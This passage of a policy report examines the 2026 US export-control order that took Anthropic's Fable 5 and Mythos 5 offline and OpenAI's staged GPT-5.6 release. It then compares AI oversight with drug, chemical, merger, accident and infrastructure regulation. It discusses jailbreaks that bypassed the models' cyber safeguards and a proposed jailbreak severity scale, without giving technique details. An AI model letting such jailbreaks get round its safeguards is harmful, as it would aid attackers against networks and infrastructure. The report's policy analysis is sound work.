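Anthropic's account is much milder. The company says Fable identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on writing the demonstration code could do it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way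 out of line" with the report's contents.

The public evidence favours Anthropic, but the company supplied nearly all of it. The administration has not published a technical case for the order. If Anthropic accurately relayed CAISI's praise for Fable's original safeguards, it is hard to see what the emergency was.

Still, officials had some reason to act before they knew how far the jailbreak went. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, pointed out in its newsletter (*AISN #75*) that Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to bypass, the public effectively had the model without them.

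AISI's results made that a reasonable worry. Judging by the published descriptions, its jailbreak seems at least as troubling as Amazon's, because it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. Anthropic disclosed it on launch day, but there is no sign that any American official acted on it. The government institute's public finding apparently had less effect than a chief executive's phone call to a cabinet member.

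Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks, and no change to Fable would have sped that up. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Each problem needs a different remedy, and Lutnick did not specify in his letter which problem the government had in mind.

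### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls mostly work through published rules, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately inform one company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. The department has often used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

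Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order, however, applied equally to a nurse in Canada. Lutnick also cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

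The bigger legal problem is that people who use Fable never receive the model. Its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers Anthropic controls. A user in Paris sends text and gets text back. Foreign companies have long used American software this way without an export licence.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's home country. The rule applies only if there is a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover.

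Commerce could answer that giving a rival access to a model amounts to slowly handing it over, because the rival can ask it an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing, because BIS does not count handing over a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

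Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a single answer from Fable could qualify if it helped someone build or operate a hacking tool. That might justify controls on dangerous answers. To justify controls on the whole model this way, the government would have to show that Fable's filters could not block such answers, which was in dispute.

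Congress appears to have noticed the gap. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the export control list, but Trump's officials rescinded that rule in 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It argued that remote use of a model is not a release of its technology, and that the models are informational materials, which one of the main sanctions laws exempts from control. Commerce withdrew the order a week later,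 which left the court much less to decide.

Anthropic had the most to gain from suing, but it obeyed and negotiated. A court case could have taken months, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. The government can therefore take a model off the market as quickly with a power of doubtful legality as with a clearly legal one, and it may never have to defend that power in court.

Few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler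 pointed to CAISI. In S&P Global's account, he did not say whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the organisations on the list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

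In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. During the talks, officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could get round, but they eventually accepted this filter against one technique. Many security experts consider safeguards that nobody can get round impossible for any model.

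The order also got the government better access. Anthropic promised earlier access to new models and their safeguards when a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff to work beside the government's testers and computing power for their research. It began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the two sides a more definite basis for their argument on 12 June.

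Whether Anthropic would have built the filter anyway depends on whose account of that Friday is right. Either way, customers lost Fable for nearly three weeks, and Mythos partners lost a tool for defending their networks because of a flaw in safeguards that their version did not have. The cybersecurity adviser Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government that many partners had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

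### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was close to Mythos at hacking. OpenAI said that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

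OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout and launched the limited version on 26 June. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company submitted customers' names and the government responded to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". The earliest of the messages about trusted partners that the White House withheld dates from the day before the launch.

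OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It did not reply when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied with a nonbinding request. In its announcement, OpenAI called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it complied partly because it expected that refusing would delay the wider launch. The general release followed in July.

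The Fable order does not fully explain why OpenAI cooperated. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of attacks on its own safeguards before the general launch, so it may have lost less time than the announcement implied. The order may still have influenced Altman, who had just seen a competitor turn down a request and lose its best product the same day.

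| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, spring | Opposed about 70 more users | None reported | Negotiated a list, then added to it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign nationals | Export control law, disputed | Switched both off for everyone |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Asked for a launch to approved partners only | None reported | Agreed, and objected in public |

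### The charge of de facto licensing

A person familiar with the Fable order told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and added that companies "will not screw with the White House". Several officials spoke as if it were one. One said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

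The White House's denial that permission is required or granted accurately describes the law, but it doesn't address the charge, which is about how companies behave.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan quote both. Rozenshtein, who is less hostile to licensing, described the June order as a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts.

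Together, their complaints imply that informal licensing can be worse than either a licensing law or no power at all. If the government can't delay or block a release, a developer knows when it can launch, and everyone knows whom to blame if the launch goes badly. Under a licensing law, the developer knows what it has to prove and can appeal if the agency refuses. Informal licensing removes the certainty about timing and blame without providing clear requirements or a right to appeal.

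According to Anthropic's side, the company had told the government Fable's launch date and heard no objection, but the lack of an objection did not protect it three days later. A law with a default rule would have required the government to object before 9 June or explain afterwards what had changed.

The critics also worry about favouritism. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly did not plan to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

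The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes it less likely that officials were acting purely out of a vendetta against Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. A source told Axios that this was "what's happening with models of that caliber". But the government made a polite request to OpenAI before its launch, while it gave Anthropic an order after its model was already out. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models, how the companies behaved, or whom officials liked.

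Supporters of the June order can reply that the government had to use the power it had. Just Security observed that Commerce may have no option except one-off private letters unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid, few of the order's critics would have wanted Lutnick to wait for Congress. That is an argument for having some emergency power, but a much weaker defence of using this one for nearly three weeks on disputed evidence.

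### The case for agency threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, offered a more general defence of informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). Wu considers an official facing a new technology or business practice that nobody yet understands well. A formal rule would be based on a guess, and a bad rule is slow to repeal. Doing nothing lets harmful practices become established. The official can instead send a warning letter or make a speech, backed by the power to make a rule or bring a case. If the warning is mistaken, the official can easily drop it.

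Wu argues that threats are justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are uncertain, but are much harder to defend in a settled industry. They can also be a step toward law, because the agency learns from them what a sensible rule would require.

Frontier AI in June 2026 closely fit Wu's conditions. There was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak, the leading models were changing every few weeks, and officials had never dealt with a model like Mythos. GPT-5.6 is the stronger example for Wu's side. The government asked for a short delay, got it without a statute or a lawsuit, and allowed general release within weeks. Had Congress created a licensing agency in 2024, that agency might still have been settling its procedures.

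The Fable case fits this pattern less well. An official who makes a threat is supposed to leave the company time to respond, and Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. The letter was also private, so other developers had to work out from leaks what the government would not tolerate. And a threat is an easy substitute for a rule only if the agency could make the rule, but Commerce may not have had the power it threatened to use against Anthropic.

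Wu's argument also weakens with time, because it justifies informality while the government is still learning. By December the administration had had half a year to turn its experience into public rules, but it kept the framework it wrote secret. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

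Kessler was more open about threats when Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the route in the June executive order. CAISI can still only persuade, but a developer that turns it down now knows that BIS, which is in the same department, can send a letter.

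### The limits of the latent power

The export control order on Fable applied to foreign nationals. It became a complete block only because Anthropic could not tell them from Americans and so shut out both. A developer that checked its customers' passports could obey the same order and keep selling to Americans. The order would then do nothing to stop an American criminal from using the model.

The power is weakest against open-weight models, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Officials would have to act before the developer published the weights, so they would need to know beforehand what the model could do.

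Commerce also has no legal obligation to respond to a warning from CAISI or AISI, however serious, so a busy or sympathetic secretary could ignore one as easily as a developer could. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asks who has the final say under Executive Order 14409 when government testers and a developer disagree about a model's safety. The order does not specify this. In June, whichever official was willing to sign a letter made the decision, and the testers had no formal part in it.

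It is hard to know how often the government has used informal pressure since. Both its request about GPT-5.6 and its September request about AISI's testing became public through the press. If a developer quietly postponed a launch after a phone call, there would be no public record, and neither side would have much reason to mention it.

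## What happened when drugs, chemicals, mergers and accidents were reviewed under different powers

The American interventions of 2026 are too few and too secret to show what a formal power to block releases would add to testing. Other industries have much longer records. American regulators gained stronger powers over drugs in 1962 and over chemicals in 2016. Competition authorities stopped hearing about many small mergers in 2001, and accident investigators have never been able to compel anyone.

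### Drugs before and after 1962

Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block a new drug, but a company could start selling it if the agency failed to object in time. Congress (1938) set this rule in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company filed an application with its safety tests, and the application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials postponed it in writing, to no later than 180 days after filing. Officials could also refuse the application, after offering the company a hearing, if the tests were inadequate or there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. They did not have to prove that it was dangerous.

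Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, because they thought it would be easy for a beginner. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, because the drug would be approved automatically if they "forgot that the 60 days had elapsed". She understood that a drug had once been approved this way.

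Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a second pharmacologist, all found gaps in the file. Most of the thirty or so doctors' reports in it were "more testimonials than scientific studies". In November, just before the review period ended, Kelsey told the manufacturer, Merrell, that its application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this started a new 60-day review period. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and the review period started again.

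Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell whether a drug that did this to adults might also harm a foetus. The company had no study of women who took it throughout pregnancy and was unwilling to do one, though it agreed to print a warning on the label. Kelsey and Merrell were still arguing on 30 November 1961, when the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects.

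WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports over 2,500 thalidomide cases in Germany and 17 in the United States. Canada, which had licensed the drug and had about a tenth of the American population, had at least 56 cases, according to *The Thalidomide Disaster*, a Time report from the period.

Kelsey held up thalidomide because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. She had not discovered that it causes birth defects, and the proof of that came from countries where people were already taking it. If she had needed to prove the danger first, the drug would have gone on sale. This matters for AI because testers often can't establish what a model is unable to do, as the British government admits about its own tests.

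Merrell behaved much as supporters of a veto expect companies to behave. It accepted a warning label, which was cheap, but refused a study, which was expensive. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter about nerve damage and did not mention it until Kelsey asked, which fits the worry among opponents of a veto that companies volunteer less to an agency that can refuse them.

If officials had counted strictly from the first filing, the 180 days would have run out around March 1961, and the FDA would have had to refuse the drug formally or let it go on sale. The "incomplete" letters gave the agency almost nine more months. The release-by-default law worked in this case because one reviewer kept sending those letters while the company telephoned to say that it wanted the pills on sale before Christmas, its best season for sedatives.

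The 1938 law also gave Kelsey no power to stop Merrell from handing out tablets to doctors, supposedly for trials, while it waited for approval. Merrell told many of the doctors not to bother much with records. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 2.5 million tablets, over 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. When Kelsey asked who was testing the drug, Merrell gave her thirty or forty names, and the FDA got the full list only in April 1962. The FDA linked about ten of the 17 American cases to these tablets and the rest to pills that people had obtained abroad, though the encyclopedia attributes all 17 to the trials. By either count, most of the traced American harm came from the tablets Merrell gave to doctors, even though the FDA had kept the drug off the market.

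The scandal ended a five- or six-year fight in Congress. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, no company may sell a new drug until officials approve it. Officials have 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if they miss the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug without approval. The company must also present "substantial evidence" that the drug works. If an approved drug turns out to be an imminent hazard, the secretary of the department can suspend the approval immediately. The secretary cannot delegate that decision, and the company gets an expedited hearing. After the order against Fable, Anthropic asked for a similar power with a procedure attached.

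Kelsey thought the greatest change was that companies now had to send the FDA their evidence before giving a drug to the first human volunteer. Anthropic's partners were likewise using Mythos without a public launch. A veto over public launches alone would not cover that use, just as the 1938 law did not cover Merrell's doctors.

Other parts of the thalidomide case apply less well to AI models. Thalidomide was the same drug in Germany and the United States, so German evidence settled the American question. A developer can change a model within weeks and often launches it in many countries on the same day, so a cautious regulator can't wait to learn from another country's experience. Inspectors also can't collect copied model weights the way the FDA could collect leftover tablets, though that recall took until July 1962. Harm from a model is also harder to trace. Thalidomide caused a rare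 and striking deformity, and doctors still needed about four years to connect it with the drug.

### Chemicals before and after 2016

Congress made a similar change to the rules for industrial chemicals in June 2016. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. It could then go ahead unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and taken action, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Since the change, nobody may make a new chemical until the EPA has reached a finding about its risk. The law still gives the agency 90 days, with a possible extension of 90 more, but a manufacturer can no longer go ahead if the deadline passes without a finding.

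Two sets of EPA figures, *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, allow a rough comparison.

| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 40,151 submitted | 2,267 completed |
| Orders that restricted or barred the chemical | 1,729 (4%) | 1,024 (45%) |
| Separate rules on new uses, after review | 1,557 (4%) | Not counted separately |
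| Notices that companies withdrew | 2,082 (5%), in the face of EPA action | 466 (21%), for any reason |

Before 2016 the EPA "dropped" about 80% of new chemicals from review and let them go to market. Orders, rules and withdrawals together affected about 13% of notices. The EPA's earlier *Summary of Accomplishments* put the share at about 10% by 2004. The old power was still quite useful. More companies withdrew their notices under pressure than accepted an order, as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory would predict of an agency that could escalate.

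The change in default may not explain all of the rise from 4% to 45%. Companies submitted 167 standard notices in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 589 in 2015, and the chemicals they still submit may differ from the ones they used to. The two columns also cover slightly different kinds of notice. These are counts of decisions, so they don't show how many people avoided an illness because the EPA restricted a chemical.

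Results also changed sharply from one year to another, even when Congress had not amended the law. According to GAO's figures for standard notices, the EPA cleared 39 of 322 chemicals without restrictions in 2017 (12%) and 239 of 292 in 2019 (82%). The new default forced officials to reach a finding but left them a lot of freedom over which one. They have rarely kept a chemical off the market altogether. The EPA did so 23 times in nine years, counting cases where it only wanted more tests first, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders in March 2024.

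The change led to delays. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. In 2019, 69% of the standard reviews took more than 180 days, and in the first months of 2022, 90% did. There are no comparable figures for earlier decades, but a slow review then did not usually delay a company, because the law let it start production after 90 days.

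Part of the backlog dates from the first day of the new law, when the EPA restarted the review period for 337 pending notices, according to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. The EPA mostly blames a lack of money and staff. The number of formal findings it had to make grew about fivefold, while its funding for the programme stayed roughly level for six years. GAO agreed that resources were short but also faulted the agency for not planning its recruitment.

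The queue had not cleared by 28 May 2026, when 416 of 453 pending notices were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the trade association's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The association wants the law changed and chooses figures that support its case, but GAO's figures are nearly as bad. When GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for a later audit, 16 said delays had affected their business, Manufacturing Dive reports. Slow reviews can also make people less safe, because they delay some new chemicals designed to replace more dangerous ones. By August 2026 the Senate was considering an overhaul of the law. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners warned that it would expose children to greater risk (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)).

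The EPA's record with older chemicals gives reason to doubt that it is better to let products out and deal with the bad ones later. In December 2016 the agency began evaluating ten substances already on the market, including asbestos. It found that all ten presented an unreasonable risk. By February 2023 it had proposed restrictions on one of them and had completed none.

An AI regulator would have a big advantage over the EPA because there are very few frontier models. Hundreds of new chemicals arrive every year, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. A well-staffed agency could probably avoid a queue, but a queue would do far more damage than it does for chemicals. A chemical company that waits six months can still sell the product for decades. OpenAI launched two successors to GPT-5.5 within about five months, so a 180-day review of that model would have ended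 after both had launched.

Conditions are also easier to enforce on a chemical than on an open-weight model. The EPA can limit how much of a substance a factory makes or how workers handle it, and every additional tonne has to be manufactured. A government could impose similar conditions on a model that runs on the developer's servers. But copies of an open-weight model cost almost nothing to make, and anyone who has one can try to strip out the safeguards.

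### Mergers with and without notice

American competition authorities have long been able to ask a court to stop a merger that would reduce competition, but for decades they often found out too late. Firms merged quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials noticed. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how Congress dealt with these "midnight mergers" in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information. After that, the merger can go ahead unless they persuade a judge to block it.

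Agencies that review mergers receive compulsory notice and can delay a deal, but only a court can block it.

Starting in 2001, Congress exempted many smaller mergers from advance reporting by raising the threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* traces this change over two decades. The agencies could still investigate the exempt mergers and sue under competition law, but the companies no longer had to notify them beforehand.

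In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with deals whose treatment stayed the same. Investigations of the exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributed effectively all of the rise to firms responding to the lighter scrutiny. Even small deals can matter, because two clinics or two gravel pits may be the only ones in a town.

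Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the study counts mergers without showing that they harmed competition. The criticism is fair, because some small rivals merge to run one business more cheaply than two. Research on American dialysis clinics, summarised by Microeconomic Insights, partly answers it. Exempt mergers between clinics almost completely escaped enforcement, and they made local markets more concentrated and the quality of care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced a benefit of roughly $2 billion at a cost of about $10 million. These findings come from a single, unusually local industry, so they may not apply to others.

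Courts rarely have to block a merger. In his *Online Appendix* (2018), Wollmann notes that most mergers the agencies challenge go ahead in a changed form. For example, a chain might agree to sell its clinics in the towns where both companies operate. Supporters of a veto hope for this kind of bargaining between a regulator and an AI developer. In merger review, it takes place under a default rule that favours the companies.

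Merger reporting changes what companies do because a lawsuit may follow. Opponents of a veto could also cite this example, since the agencies cannot forbid a merger on their own authority. CAISI, however, receives notice but cannot threaten to sue. After 2001, the agencies could sue over small mergers but were not notified of them, and their power achieved almost nothing. The Commerce Department's latent power over AI models has the same weakness, because officials can use it only on models they know to be dangerous.

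Wollmann's result also shows a risk of using thresholds, because firms did more of what the government had stopped looking at. A developer could similarly design models to stay just under a threshold for AI testing. Executive Order 14409 makes that harder by keeping its threshold secret, although a developer can ask whether a particular model counts.

Judges can decide merger cases because they have more than a century of precedent to draw on, but no court has had to decide how much help with hacking is too much for an AI model to give. Economists can also measure the harm from mergers by comparing towns where clinics merged with towns where they did not. A frontier model is released everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. The closest AI equivalent of a midnight merger, one completed before regulators can challenge it, is publishing a model's weights. A court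 can break up a merged company, at great expense, but it cannot undo the release.

### Accident investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent more. No company or government agency has to follow its recommendations, and the trade magazine Progressive Railroading notes that they are often dismissed or only partly adopted, or need an act of Congress. Of the bodies compared here, the NTSB has the powers closest to those of CAISI and AISI.

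Even so, recipients accept most of the NTSB's recommendations. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and the rates for the years in between all fall within 80.5% to 82.5%. Rates this steady look like running totals rather than separate annual results. Either way, the board has persuaded recipients about four times in five, which is the best evidence from these fields that expert advice can work without compulsion.

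An acceptance rate can be misleading because it counts a new checklist and the re-equipping of a national railway network as one recommendation each, as the board's advice on trains shows. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The board first recommended automatic train control the next year. The modern version, positive train control, prevents train collisions and derailments caused by speeding, and keeps trains out of work zones and away from switches left in the wrong position (NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019)).

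The railways did not install positive train control across the network, and the board kept recommending it. By its own count, the board investigated 154 accidents from 1969 onwards that the system would have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Safety+Health, and the board issued 82 recommendations on the subject. The system was on the board's list of "most wanted" improvements in almost every year from 2001, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

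Congress made the system compulsory in 2008, after another fatal collision, at Chatsworth in California, but the railways took another twelve years to comply. Few met the first deadline, in 2015, and the safety magazine ISHN reported that 83% of passenger locomotives still lacked a working system when the second passed, at the end of 2018. In January 2021 the NTSB (2021) closed three of its key recommendations because the railways had met the final deadline two weeks earlier, half a century after the first recommendation. Some of that time went on developing the technology, which did not exist in its present form in 1970, so not all of the delay was refusal.

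Recipients accepted most of the NTSB's recommendations but put off the most expensive ones, though the NTSB's table doesn't give a separate acceptance rate for those. AI developers' responses to AISI and CAISI look similar so far, with many patched filters and no reported launch delays.

The board also has advantages that AI testers lack. It publishes its recommendations and names the organisation that should act on each. It usually makes them after a widely reported crash, whereas AISI warns about things that have not happened yet. Some of its recommendations go to regulators who can compel an industry to act, so its success rate partly reflects their powers. Even with these advantages, the board needed 38 years and another crash to get a law on train control.

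AI developers can sometimes act on safety advice much faster than railways could. Railways had to fit equipment to thousands of locomotives and along their tracks, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every customer within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. When a fix takes so little effort, advice alone may be enough. But advice about trains stays useful for decades because the trains are still running, while a recommendation about one model is of little use once the next model has replaced it. A recommendation about the safeguards of an open-weight model is too late once the model is released.

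### What the default rules changed

| Rules | If the agency says nothing | What officials must do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 | The company may sell from the sixtieth day | Postpone, or refuse after offering a hearing |
| Drugs, 1962 | The company may not sell | Defend a refusal at a hearing, if the company asks for one |
| Chemicals, 1976 | The company may start production after 90 days | Find an unreasonable risk and act on it |
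| Chemicals, 2016 | The company may not start production | Reach a finding and issue an order |
| Larger mergers, 1976 | The deal closes after the waiting period | Win in court |
| Accident recommendations | Everyone carries on as before | Persuade somebody |
| Frontier models, Executive Order 14409 | The developer releases the model when it likes | Persuade the developer, or find another law |

When an agency is slow, the default rule mainly determines who bears the consequences. The EPA had roughly the same budget before and after the rule changed in 2016, and it never had enough staff to examine every new chemical properly. Under the old rule, the public was exposed to chemicals that nobody had assessed. Now manufacturers have to wait for the assessment, as do customers who might have preferred a safer product.

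Defaults have less effect on how strict a regulator is. Kelsey kept a dangerous drug off the market for over a year under a rule that favoured release, while the EPA cleared four in five chemicals without restrictions in 2019 under a rule that favoured waiting. Under either kind of rule, officials can usually be as strict or as lenient as they want. The default matters most when nobody is paying attention, which is why the FDA had a reminder on the fifty-ninth day.

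A missed deadline matters more when the mistake can't be repaired. Officials who overlook a bad merger can still sue afterwards, so it is tolerable to let mergers proceed by default when the deadline passes. If the FDA had overlooked thalidomide, no later order could have helped the children it harmed. A model on a developer's servers is closer to the merger case because the developer can switch it off. An open-weight model is closer to thalidomide, since its weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Experience in other fields therefore gives little support to a single default for all frontier models.

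Neither default affects a product the agency never hears of. Competition officials kept all their legal powers over small mergers but stopped using them, and the FDA spent more than a year reviewing a drug without knowing that over a thousand doctors already had it. Executive Order 14409 lets developers decide whether to submit a model, so a stricter default would bind only those that chose to submit one.

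## What critical infrastructure shows about inspection and compulsion

Private companies own most American pipelines and chemical plants and much of the power grid. The federal government regulates these companies and also helps them defend against attackers, some of whom work for foreign states. Testing AI models before release combines the two roles, because an agency that inspects a developer's product can also help hospitals and utilities prepare for it.

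### Electricity before and after enforceable standards

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and cut out. An alarm system at the utility FirstEnergy had failed, so its controllers did not react in time, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry's own body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), had already written reliability standards, and investigators from the two countries concluded that FirstEnergy had broken several of them. But the standards were voluntary, and NERC could not fine anyone.

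Congress made reliability standards for the power grid enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) still writes the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them, and it can reject a draft or order NERC to cover a new subject. Since June 2007, companies that break a standard have faced fines, which Congress originally capped at $1 million a day. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to draw on developers' expertise while keeping the final decision on the tests.

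Cold-weather failures on the grid are better evidence about advice than the blackout is. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold, but did not require it. Ten years later another freeze shut down many plants, some for the same reasons, and more than 200 people died in Texas. Binding cold-weather standards followed. FERC and NERC had been able to enforce standards since 2007, but in 2011 they had not decided to write one for cold weather.

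### What Colonial Pipeline postponed

Pipeline companies faced no such rules. In May 2021 two FERC commissioners, quoted by the National Security Archive (2021), said there were "no comparable mandatory standards" for nearly 3 million miles of American pipelines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had overseen pipeline security since 2001. It published guidelines and offered reviews. It recommended but did not require that companies report cyberattacks, according to E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight*.

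On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, found that criminals had locked some of its business computers. It shut the whole pipeline for about a week and paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in physical and cybersecurity reviews, according to the chairwoman's opening statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021). Colonial put off both kinds and several times did not answer TSA's emails. The cybersecurity review was a Validated Architecture Design Review, in which government specialists study the layout of a company's network and analyse traffic from its critical parts. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Colonial and TSA discussed scheduling this review three times in a year. Colonial cited the pandemic and a move to a new headquarters as reasons for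 the delay. It agreed to the review three weeks after the attack, but by mid-June it had still not agreed to the physical one.

Nobody knows whether the review would have prevented the attack. The intruder logged in on 29 April with an employee's username and password, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In late March, TSA and Colonial had tentatively discussed holding a review in mid-May, which would have been too late. A review in 2020, when TSA first asked, would have left time to tighten the login system, but Colonial could have ignored the advice. Colonial had also paid four outside firms to assess its security over the previous four years, and their assessments did not prevent the attack.

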